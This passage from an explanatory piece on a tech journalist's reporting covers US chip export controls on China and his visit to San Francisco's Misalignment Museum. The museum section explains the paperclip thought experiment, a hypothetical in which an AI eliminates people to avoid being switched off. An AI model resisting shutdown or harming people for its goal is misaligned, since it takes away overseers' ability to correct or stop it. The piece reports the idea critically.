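Critics also objected that the controls would speed up China's efforts to make more sophisticated chips itself, a point Marc Einstein, a research director at Counterpoint Research, made to Lim. Leswing would have recognized the argument from his 2015 article on China's plan for its own phone software. If the critics are right, the controls could work in the short run but weaken American companies later.

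The April headline was out of date by July 2025, when the Trump administration reversed course and assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments, according to Becher in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. Reporters covering the subject had to explain the previous rule again each time a new one came out.

### The Misalignment Museum

Leswing has also covered the fear that AI itself could become dangerous. In 2023 he visited the Misalignment Museum, a temporary exhibition in San Francisco, for CNBC. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what people intended. This can happen because its designers described the goal badly or because training gave the system a goal they didn't intend.

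The exhibition's curator, Audrey Kim, told ScienceAlert that visitors enter a world in which artificial general intelligence has already destroyed most of humanity. The term usually means an AI that can match people across most intellectual work. A monitor at the entrance displays descriptions of visitors based on their clothes and faces, with an apology to them for the killing.

One of the main exhibits is "Paperclip Embrace", a sculpture of two people hugging, made from about 15,000 paper clips. It refers to a thought experiment, summarized by Mission Local (2023), in which programmers tell a powerful AI to make as many paper clips as possible and give it no other values. The AI has a reason to get rid of people, even if it doesn't hate them, because they might switch it off and then fewer paper clips would be made.

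The argument explains well why intelligence alone would not make a machine safe. It is much less useful for judging how likely such a disaster is, because it assumes that someone would build a system powerful enough to defeat humanity, give it a single crude goal and fail to notice the problem in time. Researchers disagree about whether more realistic systems could go wrong in a similar way. Kim, whose aim was more modest, told Mission Local that something tangible to look at can help people understand the subject.

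The museum presents an easier version of the problem that Business Insider had with the Magic Leap photo, because the curator speaks under her own name and no visitor will mistake the end of the world for an established fact. A reporter can describe the scenario, attribute it to the people who believe in it and leave readers to judge. Leswing's choice to write about the exhibition shows that he thought it would interest CNBC's audience, but it doesn't show his own opinion of AI risk.
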